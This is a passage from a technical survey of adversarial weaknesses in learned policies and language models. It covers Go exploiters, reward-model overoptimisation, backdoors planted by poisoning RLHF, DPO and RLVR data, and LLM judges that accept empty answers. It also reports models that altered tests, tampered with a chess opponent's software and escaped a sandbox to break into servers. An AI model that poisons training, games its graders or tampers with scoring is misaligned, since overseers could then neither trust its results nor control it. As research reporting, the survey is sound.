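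Strength in ordinary play was a poor guide to how exploitable a method was. EMAgnet, which keeps a policy close to a running average of its earlier weights, beat both versions of PPO head to head, yet exploiters earned their highest returns against it. The best method in direct play, which trains a policy mostly against past versions of itself that it loses to, was exploited less than EMAgnet but not clearly less than PPO. These comparisons are tentative because McDonald and colleagues tuned all the methods only roughly, and the difference in exploitability between EMAgnet and PPO was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

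The true exploitability could be considerably higher, because an opponent who mastered the game's most demanding special attack might win more often. The attack requires holding the attack button for 15 consecutive decisions and then choosing a direction. Random play does this about 0.001% of the time, and the trained policies almost never used it. The exploiters learned with the same settings as one of the PPO versions, so they probably rarely discovered it either.

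A policy trained with exploiters can still lose to new ones. Ding's *Reinforcement Learning* includes an earlier benchmark based on Street Fighter II, a commercial fighting game. It compared six training methods, including a league like AlphaStar's. The league's best agent had the highest rating on one side of the screen and nearly the highest on the other. New exploiters still won 94% of games against it on both sides, and between 88% and 100% against agents from the other methods. Human players could also beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks. This league was much smaller than DeepMind's, so the result doesn't show that the final AlphaStar was equally weak.

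*VGC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for competitive Pokémon battles, also shows a gap between ordinary opponents and dedicated ones. Its best agent won some games against a player who had qualified for the world championships. But after 3 million training steps, exploiters won about 100% of games against its strongest agents, and strong human players learned to beat the best agent after enough games in a row.

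An agent for Generals.io has done better against people. In this strategy game, each player expands across a partly hidden map and tries to capture the opponent's base. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained the agent for seven days on four graphics processors. It played only against its current version, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. For real games, they used an average of the weights from roughly the last thousand rounds of training. They hoped this average would retain good responses to opponents that the latest version no longer met.

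The agent spent two months on the public ladder and came first in all ten weekly standings. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games, and 69.6% of those against human players rated 100 or more. It also beat the two highest-rated humans, by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18.

This is better evidence than a short exhibition match. The agent's weights stayed the same, so regular opponents had time to look for a repeatable trick, and the player who met the agent 256 times still lost 74% of the games. But a person who plays a few hundred games explores far less than an adversary that trains for 20 million steps. Straka and colleagues did not train an exploiter in their main experiments. An earlier self-play agent for the same game had settled on an overly aggressive, exploitable strategy when it learned from wins and losses alone.

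## From 2022: rewards as the weak point of language models

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning have to build the reward themselves, because no fixed rules determine whether an answer is good in the way that the rules of a game determine who has won. They use either a second neural network that imitates human judgement or an automatic check of the answer. Both make mistakes, which the model in training can learn to exploit without anyone intending it. An outsider who can tamper with the feedback or the training problems can also add mistakes on purpose.

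### From human preferences to a reward

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, the observation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. An episode is usually one whole answer, with the reward at the end.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, divide reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into four steps:

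1. Developers train an existing language model further on example conversations.
2. The model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a person picks the better one.
3. Developers train a reward model, a network that outputs a single score, to rate the chosen answer above the rejected one.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, often PPO, adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

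The reward model learns from the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))),

where r is the score. A lead of 1 point means that about 73% of people should prefer A, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

In the last step, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀:

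E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π, π₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the answers y that the new model writes to prompts x. If each of these answers is 7.4 times as likely as before, KL is 2. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a related method, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers.

### Automatic checks of answers and code

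Mathematics problems often have a known answer, and developers can test a program by running it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses such checks in place of a reward model. In the common version that Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, describe, called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same problem. The checker gives each one a reward rᵢ, and the algorithm compares it with the rest of the group:

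Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If two of eight answers are right and get 1 point each, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an A of 1.73 and each wrong one an A of −0.58. The update makes every token of a right answer more likely and every token of a wrong one less likely. Because the checker tests only the result, a right answer with a faulty explanation gets the same score as one with a sound explanation.

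### Pushing a learned reward too hard

A higher score from a reward model doesn't always mean a better answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far scores and quality diverge. Human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights replaced human raters. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these choices and then optimised a language model from the GPT-3 family against each proxy.

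They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, without a penalty for leaving the starting model. The other was best-of-n sampling, where the model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In both cases the true reward, meaning the gold model's score, rose at first and later fell, although the proxy's score had gone on rising. With d = √KL as the distance from the starting model, the true reward followed

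R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, and

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n.

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how fast that gain erodes. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. The table shows the calculation for α = 1 and β = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration.

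| Distance d | KL | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.72 (the peak) | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5.44 | 29.6 | 0.83 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |

For any positive α and β, the model keeps 61% of its best gain at twice the peak distance and none of it at 2.72 times the peak distance. A developer who watched only the proxy's score would see steady progress throughout.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the true reward and the errors both follow bell curves with equal variance, half of any rise in the proxy's score is a real improvement, so the true reward still rises, but more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the proxy trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in all the training comparisons, the proxy may favour length without limit, and the language model will keep adding text long after it stops helping.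 The researchers had seen models write very long answers in this way. As with the agent that trained inside a simulated Doom, ordinary training led the model to inputs that a network misjudges.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gain eroded more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training but reached its peak at almost the same distance. At any given distance, the true reward was the same with or without the KL penalty. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

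Fresh feedback should help more. If developers collect new comparisons and train a new proxy k times, at regular intervals, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. In the example above, training a new proxy at d = 2.72 would raise the true reward at d = 5.44 from 0.83 to 2.72. This prediction assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that the distances from successive rounds can be added together, which the researchers did not test.

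### Over-optimisation since 2022

The 2022 experiment used small, old models, and its coefficients may not apply to current ones, but the same curve has appeared in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to results from methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse.

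Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the preference data limits the gain. In a simplified model of the task, they proved that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ · √(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true reward among possible answers, and p is the share of answers that suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Even a perfect choice among N random draws from a bell curve beats the average by only about √(2 log N) standard deviations.

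With 10,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the limit is 3.3σ. A hundred times as much data raises it to only 4.5σ. With the smaller data set, a KL above 5.3 brings no further guaranteed room for improvement and risks over-optimisation, so the data should determine how far the model may move.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion weights, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion weights, and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the results. They used best-of-n and a method that reweights the starting model's answers, so the formula may fit PPO less closely.

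Both studies used a network in place of human judges, so they did not account for the mistakes people make. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF can make a language model's answers more convincing to human raters even when the answers are wrong. A reward model that predicted the raters' choices more accurately would not correct this, because the choices themselves would be mistaken.

### Poisoned human feedback

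All the failures above can happen when everyone involved is honest. Rando and Tramèr studied a dishonest annotator who adds a secret trigger to some prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The annotator aims to create a universal backdoor, which makes the finished model comply with any harmful request that contains the trigger.

They simulated this with a public set of about 42,500 comparisons and the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of the language model LLaMA-2. The table shows the share of test pairs in which the smaller reward model scored the harmless answer higher.

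| Poisoned share of the data | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

About 210 poisoned comparisons were enough to reverse the reward model's preference, and an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the change. The backdoor carried over to the finished language model only when about 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,100, were poisoned, but 3% was enough if the reinforcement learning ran for twice as long or the attacker targeted a single topic.

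Attackers had planted backdoors in game-playing agents by altering as few as one step in 4,000, but they set the rewards directly, whereas an annotator influences only the reward model. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes its own answers, and if it rarely writes a harmful one, the poisoned reward model has little to reinforce. Rando and Tramèr doubted that an attacker could control 5% of the data in practice. They also assumed in their experiment that nobody checked the labels and that both stages of training used the same prompts.

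Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested newer models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, and examined the training stages separately. Poisoning 2% of the refusals among the example conversations planted a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, but later training on clean preferences suppressed it almost completely. Poisoning 5% of the preference data for the reward model also had almost no effect by itself. Together, the two attacks produced a strong backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest, which has 1.7 billion weights. The clean preference training had apparently hidden the first backdoor without removing it.

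In 2023, Rando and Tramèr left the poisoned data in the example conversations too. They reported that their attack also works when those conversations are clean, but Sanderson and colleagues found that it then mostly fails. The two studies used different models and conversations, so the share of data an attacker needs probably depends on the details of training.

DPO was easier to poison. The table shows how often, in percent, the smallest Qwen3 model answered harmful requests that contained the trigger.

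| Poisoned refusals in the example conversations | Poisoned preference pairs | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker does best to split a fixed budget between the stages, but their percentages refer to data sets of different sizes. 0.5% of the 4,500 refusals is only about 22 examples, while 0.5% of the preference pairs would be roughly 210 if they used the whole public set. Splitting the budget therefore seems to require even fewer examples than they suggest.

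Attackers also need fewer poisoned examples if they choose them carefully. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) reports that DPO models behaved harmfully when 0.5% of their data was poisoned, compared with 3 to 4% in earlier work. The attacker in that experiment knew the model's weights, which an annotator normally doesn't.

Some developers also train models on the votes users give to answers. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues showed that a single ordinary user could change a model's behaviour for everyone using only prompts and up or down votes. They planted invented facts, a tendency to write insecure code, and false financial news. A company that trains on votes therefore has to treat its users as possible attackers.

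### Poisoned problems and shared training

Automatic checks replace the human labels that these attacks corrupt, so Sanderson and colleagues consider GRPO essentially safe from poisoned preferences. However, attackers can still poison the training problems. Guo and colleagues planted backdoors by adding 200 poisoned problems, about 2% of the training set, without changing the checker. The table shows their results for mathematics training. "Harmful answers" is the success rate on harmful requests that contain the trigger.

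| Model | Harmful answers before training | Harmful answers after poisoned training | Maths score, clean training | Maths score, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 12.1% | 74.4% | 62.1 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 13.9% | 67.1% | 64.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 10.1% | 64.3% | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 24.6% | 73.2% | 21.3 | 21.2 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 9.0% | 75.7% | 37.9 | 38.1 |

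Poisoned science and programming problems had similar effects. The backdoor cannot be detected from the maths scores. Guo and colleagues report that 200 poisoned problems were enough to implant it, whatever the size of the training set, but they tested no model with more than 14 billion weights.

Attackers can also exploit decentralised training, in which each participant's model answers problems and all the participants learn from the pooled answers. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) made one participant in four malicious. The malicious answers passed the automatic check, but their working included unwanted content.

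The honest models learned the unwanted content because the reward for a correct result applies to every token before it. After about 40 rounds of training, they inserted an irrelevant phrase into nearly 100% of their answers. In another test, they claimed that two and two make five in around 90% of the relevant cases. In a third, more than half of their programs included a reference to outside code that an attacker might control. A fourth attack more than doubled the length of their answers, which would make the model more expensive to run.

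Blagoev and colleagues tried two defences. One checked whether the shared model would plausibly have written an answer, and the other used another language model to screen the answers. These stopped every attack except the one on length, because a long, correct answer may not be an attack. Limiting the number of tokens helps against the length attack, but the right limit depends on the task.

### Judges that accept empty answers

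Simple programs can't check every answer, for instance when a correct result can take many forms. In such cases, developers often use a language model as the judge. It receives the question, a reference answer and the new answer, and decides whether the two answers match.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered a weakness in such judges when one of their training runs collapsed. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained no attempt at a solution, yet the judge kept accepting them. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), they tested a range of judges with ten empty or nearly empty answers. The table gives the percentage that each judge accepted on a set of questions from many subjects.

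| Judge | Average over the ten answers | Worst of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, 70 billion weights | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Retrained judge, 7 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The difference between judges greatly affects training. Suppose a model can solve 30% of its problems. If the judge accepts an empty answer half the time, writing nothing scores 0.5 points on average and trying to solve the problems scores 0.3, so training favours writing nothing. If the judge accepts an empty answer only 1% of the time, writing nothing scores higher only on problems the model solves less than 1% of the time. Zhao and colleagues describe the weakness as widespread even among leading commercial models, but it was small for o1 and Claude 4 on these questions.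 On another set of questions, o1 accepted one of the ten answers 10.8% of the time.

Larger judges were often easier to fool than medium-sized ones. Asking the judge to reason step by step, or taking a majority of several verdicts, did not reliably help, but retraining did. The researchers took 20,000 opening sentences from model answers, labelled them as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The retrained judge still agreed closely with human graders.

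*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) tracked how often judges passed wrong answers during training. In one 500-step run on mathematics problems, an ordinary judge passed 216 wrong answers, 200 of them completely empty. The empty answers began at step 169. Over ten runs, using a judge hardened against such answers reduced the average number of wrong answers passed from 655 to 42. In the run with empty answers, the hardened judge passed only 11 wrong answers. These were coherent but mistaken solutions, which are harder for any judge to catch.

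These training runs involved no attacker. The language model tried many answers, and the reward reinforced those the judge accepted. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) counts this as a particular danger of this kind of training. It also describes deliberate attacks, in which a person who controls one of several competing answers writes it so that the judge prefers it. Making the judge more robust may help against both problems, but an attacker can study the judge and look for errors that ordinary training would be unlikely to reach.

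### Models that exploit the test

Like the boat that circled for points, a language model can earn its reward without doing its task. Common ways include writing longer answers and agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion. Models that write programs and run commands have more ways to do this, because they may have access to the files that determine their score.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that recent models had exploited flaws in the scoring of software and AI research tasks. Some changed the tests or the code that calculated the score. Others found a reference answer among the files and returned it without solving the problem. In the same year, Palisade Research asked reasoning models to win at chess against a stronger program, and some tried to delete or modify their opponent's software.

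The boat found its loophole by trial and error over many training episodes, so its designers could have noticed it before using the policy. A language model can find a new loophole during a single task, in an environment it wasn't trained in. Correcting the training reward therefore can't prevent every case, and the people who set a task also have to protect the scoring from tampering. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into servers of the AI company Hugging Face to look for information about the test.

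Researchers have also looked for signs of reward hacking in a model's written reasoning. A method called TRACE cuts the reasoning off at successive points and checks how early the model can get a passing result. Exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem, so an early pass suggests reward hacking. This evidence is weaker on easy problems, where an honest solution may also be short.

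## What policies share with supervised image classifiers, and what they do not

Like image classifiers, the Atari policies that failed under small input changes had convolutional layers, took images as input and learned by following gradients. Later experiments have examined these properties separately to find out which ones contribute to the failure.

### Replacing convolution in a Go program

Sensitivity to small changes in the input doesn't depend on convolution. The digit classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues fooled in 2013 had no convolutional layers, and neither did the robot policies that lost to an opponent lying on the ground.

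Convolution was still a plausible cause of a failure in the board game Go, in which players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. In 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that could beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, by surrounding and capturing a ring of its stones. This "cyclic attack" also worked on other strong programs, all of which were convolutional as far as anyone knows. KataGo's developer suggested that because a convolutional filter covers only a small part of the board, the network might evaluate the safety of stones by a local rule that fails for large groups.

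Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by building a Go program on a vision transformer. Their network divides the board into patches of 2 by 2 points, and every layer can combine information from patches that are far apart. The input and the output layers were the same as KataGo's. The program learned only from games against itself, and training its largest network took the equivalent of 563 days on one graphics processor.

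The program had to be strong, because a weak one might lose to the adversary simply by playing badly. According to *Vision transformer*, a companion page to the study, it had an estimated Elo rating of 3877 at 32,768 visits (a measure of how much it searches before each move), comparable to the strongest professionals. It also won two of three games against professionals at 65,536 visits. But it was weaker than a convolutional program using the same amount of computation.

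The transformer still lost to the cyclic attack. The original adversary, trained against KataGo but never against the transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. That adversary loses to human amateurs, so ordinary skill can't explain even these few wins. An adversary trained further against the transformer won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. A Go expert on the research team also beat the transformer by hand with the same kind of ring. The transformer misjudged ring positions even on an 11 by 11 board, so long distances can't be the only difficulty.

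The weakness therefore doesn't require convolution, but it could come from something else the two programs share. Both learned by self-play, used the same kind of search and received the same description of the board. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely cause, because it may have taught both programs a way of judging groups that works only in their own games. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would avoid the problem. In a separate 2024 study, a network that mixed convolution with a transformer handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but it was still vulnerable.

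Tseng and colleagues also report that, even after KataGo had trained on ring positions, new adversaries beat it with differently shaped rings, so a lack of rings in self-play can't be the complete explanation.

The evidence on transformers is no clearer for image classifiers. Tseng and colleagues cite several studies in which transformers withstood small changes slightly better than convolutional networks, and several others that dispute this.

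### Patterns that predict well but break easily

A different explanation is that the weakness comes from the training data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that ordinary pictures contain patterns, called non-robust features, that help predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but training a network for accuracy does not discourage it from using them.

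Suppose each of 1,000 pixels is on average 0.01 brighter in pictures of cats than in pictures of dogs, and varies independently from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier that uses a single pixel is right only 52% of the time, while one that uses the sum of all 1,000 is right 94% of the time. If an attacker darkens every pixel of the cat pictures by 0.01, the classifier that uses the sum labels 94% of them as dogs.

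The attack works by adding up many small changes, as in the linear explanation. But here the network has learned something true about the pictures, and another network trained on them will probably learn it too, which would explain why attacks transfer between networks.

A policy has no labels, so a feature is useful if it helps the policy choose actions that earn reward. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, looked for such features in deep Q-networks for six Atari games. (MDPs are Markov decision processes, here the games.) She picked one screen at random, computed a small change that made the policy choose a different action, and added that change to every screen of another episode. In some tests the other episode came from a different game.

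Korkmaz measured the damage on a scale from 0%, the policy's normal score, to 100%, the score from choosing the worst action every time. She kept the changes so small that random noise of the same overall size did little harm. The table gives averages over ten episodes for two ways of computing the change: the search by Carlini and Wagner that Lin and colleagues had used, and a variant that concentrates the change in fewer pixels.

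| Game under attack | Sparse change from the same game | Sparse change from another game | Carlini–Wagner change from another game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 76% | 50% | 2% | 8% |
| RoadRunner | 96% | 82% | 92% | 3% |
| JamesBond | 61% | 91% | 30% | 4% |
| CrazyClimber | 98% | 99% | 4% | 5% |
| TimePilot | 52% | 31% | 2% | 3% |
| Pong | 100% | 95% | 97% | 5% |

Sparse changes transferred between all the games, and sometimes did more harm than a change computed in the game under attack. The Carlini–Wagner changes did not transfer to BankHeist, CrazyClimber or TimePilot, where they did no more harm than noise. Transfer between games therefore depends a lot on how the attacker computes the change.

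Changes computed on ordinary policies also worked on policies trained with the state-adversarial method of Zhang and colleagues. A change computed on an ordinary CrazyClimber policy cut the performance of a Pong policy trained this way by 65.9%, while noise cut it by 1.9%. If the percentage is measured on a scale from 21 points to −21, the Pong score fell to about −7. A change from CrazyClimber also cut the performance of a RoadRunner policy with the same training by 54.6%, compared with 2.3% for noise.

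Korkmaz concludes that the games share non-robust features, which policies learn regardless of the training method. As further evidence, she found that a change often pushed a policy towards one action. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the altered choices were the same action, as if the change had added a signal that the policy associates with that action.

The results fit this conclusion but don't prove it. A climbing game and Pong have no obvious useful pattern in common, and the networks may instead share sensitivities because they had similar designs and received screens in the same format. Korkmaz reports consistent results for several variants of the deep Q-network, but these are closely related. The noise control is also incomplete, because noise spreads over the whole screen while the sparse changes concentrate on fewer pixels. Equally sparse random changes would have been a fairer comparison.

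Korkmaz's earlier paper, *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021), suggests that robust training partly shifts the weakness toward broader patterns in the image. She searched for the smallest image changes that altered a policy's action, all below 1/255 per pixel. She then used a Fourier transform to separate these changes into frequencies, from broad light and dark areas (low) to fine detail (high). In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the changes that fooled robustly trained policies were more concentrated in the low frequencies than those that fooled ordinary ones.

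She also set single pixels to zero and measured how much the resulting change of action lowered the policy's estimate of the return. In RoadRunner, the ordinary policy was sensitive to a part of the screen that the agent can never enter, while the robustly trained policy was sensitive to a different part. In BankHeist, both policies were sensitive to similar areas. So robust training appears to remove some sensitivities, keep others and create new ones. This may be why robustly trained policies were more vulnerable to blur, rotation and changes in brightness in her 2023 tests.

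### Image classifiers trained by reward

Researchers can also keep the pictures and the network the same and change how the network learns. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network sees a picture x and guesses a label a, which counts as its action. It receives a reward of 1 if a matches the correct label y and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends. To keep it exploring, the program replaced half of the guesses with random ones. The loss for each guess is

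−log π(a|x) · 1[a = y].

A wrong guess gives zero loss, so the picture changes the weights only when the guess is right, and then the update is the same as in supervised learning. With ten classes, the chance of a right guess is 0.05 + 0.5·π(y|x). On average, a picture therefore has about 5% of the effect it would have in supervised learning if the network gets it badly wrong, and 55% if the network recognises it with certainty. The method learns from the same labels as supervised learning, but more randomly and with less weight on difficult pictures.

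The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 pictures that a six-layer convolutional network labelled correctly under several attacks. Without an attack, ordinary supervised training reached 90.7% and reinforcement learning 88.5%. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that includes an improved form of projected gradient descent and the Square attack, which tries random changes to square areas and needs no gradients. The attacks don't all use the same limit, so the figures are best compared within each row.

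| Attack | Supervised | Reinforcement | Supervised, with adversarial training | Reinforcement, with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 5.0 | 55.8 | 5.0 | 48.6 |
| AutoAttack, improved gradient attack | 15.4 | 16.7 | 24.9 | 36.3 |
| AutoAttack, Square | 11.6 | 12.0 | 19.6 | 32.4 |
| Changes computed on the supervised network | 5.8 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 30.9 |

Reinforcement learning alone seemed to help greatly against projected gradient descent, but hardly at all against other attacks. It seemed to help because projected gradient descent failed to find harmful changes that existed within the budget. Changes computed on the supervised network with the same budget cut the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.3% (last row).

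Zou and colleagues traced this failure to the gradients. During an attack on the supervised network, successive gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the reinforcement-learning network the similarity was about −0.2, so each step tended to undo part of the one before. The gradients on that network were also much smaller. When the attack used only the sign of each gradient, as most attacks on Atari policies do, the advantage shrank to 15.8% against 13.4% at 8/255 per pixel.

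The main attack may also have been weak in general. It limits the square root of the summed squared changes to 7. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the attacker could change every one of them by 0.126, or 32 of 255 brightness levels. Changes that large should defeat almost any classifier, yet an ordinary supervised ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network, kept 46% accuracy. Zou and colleagues attribute this to smoother responses in deeper networks, but a weak attack would produce the same result.

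Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training improved robustness, and the gain remained under attacks that do not use gradients. But the reinforcement-learning networks went through the training images 2,000 times and the supervised networks only 100, so some of the gain may come from longer training on attacked images. Zou and colleagues did not test an attack designed for their defence and leave this to future work.

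A network that learns by reward can be just as sensitive to small changes as one that learns from labels when everything else is the same. The experiment covers only a small part of reinforcement learning, because a guess has no later consequences and the pictures don't depend on what the network does. It is also a reason to be cautious about the 2017 tests in which A3C and TRPO policies resisted single-step attacks better than deep Q-networks, because uninformative gradients can make a network look more robust than it is.

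### How robust image classifiers are now

Image classifiers have become much more robust since 2017, when the networks of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses 186 robustly trained classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them with AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 75.3% when the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The models date from 2018 to 2024, so newer ones may have done better.

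The table gives averages for each test. The last column compares accuracy on unaltered pictures with that of an ordinary network of the same or a related design. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories. In the second row, the budget limits the overall size of the change rather than the change to each value.

| Test and budget | Models | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Cost in ordinary accuracy |
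|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 overall | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The figures for lost accuracy are approximate, because Bunzel had to use a related design for about half of the models. They still show that robust training makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures, just as it often lowers policies' normal returns. The most robust CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary one.

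Policies have no directly comparable figure. Robustly trained Atari policies keep nearly all of their score in some games, but under a perturbation budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10. A classifier that keeps 75% accuracy has labelled a quarter of the pictures wrongly, but a policy's score does not show how many of its actions an attack changed. If an attack changes a quarter of them, the score may hardly move, or it may fall as far as if every action had changed. Lin and colleagues found the larger drop when they chose carefully which steps to attack.

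For policies, the closest equivalent to a classifier's accuracy under attack is the share of certified actions that Zhang and colleagues reported. The two measures are not quite comparable, because the share of certified actions is a proven minimum, while the classifier results come from attacks. Changing a policy's action also may not cause a mistake, whereas changing the label of a correctly classified image always does.

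### Consequences, opponents and self-made data

A policy's mistake changes the situations the policy faces afterwards, while a classifier's mistake on one picture has no effect on the next. A classifier with an error rate of one in 1,000 will mislabel an average of one picture in its first 1,000. If a robot takes wrong actions at the same rate and can never recover from the first one, it will spend an average of 368 of its first 1,000 steps in a failed state.

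Korkmaz observed this effect in Atari games. At each step under attack, she recorded which action the policy would have chosen on the unaltered screen. In RoadRunner, JamesBond and TimePilot, the mix of these actions was about the same as in a normal episode. In Pong, BankHeist and CrazyClimber it was very different, which suggests that the attack had led the agents into situations they rarely meet. The CrazyClimber agent got stuck in one place, where almost any other action would probably have freed it. But mistakes don't always accumulate, because an agent can recover, as in Kos and Song's attack on every tenth frame of Pong.

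Because a policy's actions affect what happens later, an attacker can aim to lower the return instead of targeting single decisions. Korkmaz therefore calls a direction of change highly sensitive only if moving the screens along it greatly lowers the expected return, while random changes of the same size don't. When she computed a new sparse change for every screen in JamesBond, the policy took a variety of actions and lost only 10% of its performance. A single fixed change lowered performance by 61%, because it kept pushing the policy towards one action that stopped the character from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. An attacker who compared the two by counting wrong decisions could easily have preferred the less harmful one. Attacks on classifiers rarely need this kind of planning, since each picture is a separate task.

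Another difference is that an opponent can respond to what a policy does, whereas a picture doesn't respond to the label that a classifier gives it. The opponent can watch the policy and lead it, move by move, to a position that it handles badly. The cyclic attack does this by exploiting an error like those that classifiers make. A Go network learns to predict who will win from a given position, much as a classifier predicts a label, and it predicts wrongly when it misjudges rings. The opponent steers the game into a position where that wrong prediction decides the result.

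A policy influences its own training data. If a game-playing policy wrongly rates a type of position as bad, it will avoid such positions and gather little evidence that could correct the rating. An image classifier's training set can have gaps too, but the classifier's errors don't make them larger.

The professional player Ryan Li won his first game against the transformer program after an opening pattern known as the flying dagger, which had already caused trouble for earlier Go programs. *Vision transformer* explains that KataGo had trained on hand-made positions to correct this weakness, and the new program had not. The program won the rematch, in which Li agreed to avoid the pattern. A single game is weak evidence, but it suggests that self-play can leave the same gap in networks of different designs.

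### Shared, altered and specific weaknesses

In the table, "shared" means that a weakness takes much the same form in classifiers and policies. "Altered" means that classifiers have a similar weakness, but rewards or consequences over time change how it works in policies. "Specific" means that ordinary image classification has no real equivalent.

| Weakness | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to tiny input changes | Shared | The same attacks defeat both, with or without convolution and whether the network learns from labels or rewards |
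| Transfer of attacks between networks | Shared | Attacks carry over in both cases, though often less well between different designs |
| Apparent robustness from uninformative gradients | Shared | A defence can stop one gradient attack and still fail against others |
| Memorised training examples | Shared | Both do worse on new examples when training is too narrow |
| Loss of ordinary performance from robust training | Altered | Classifiers lose accuracy; policies lose return, and may never learn the task if attacks spoil their experience |
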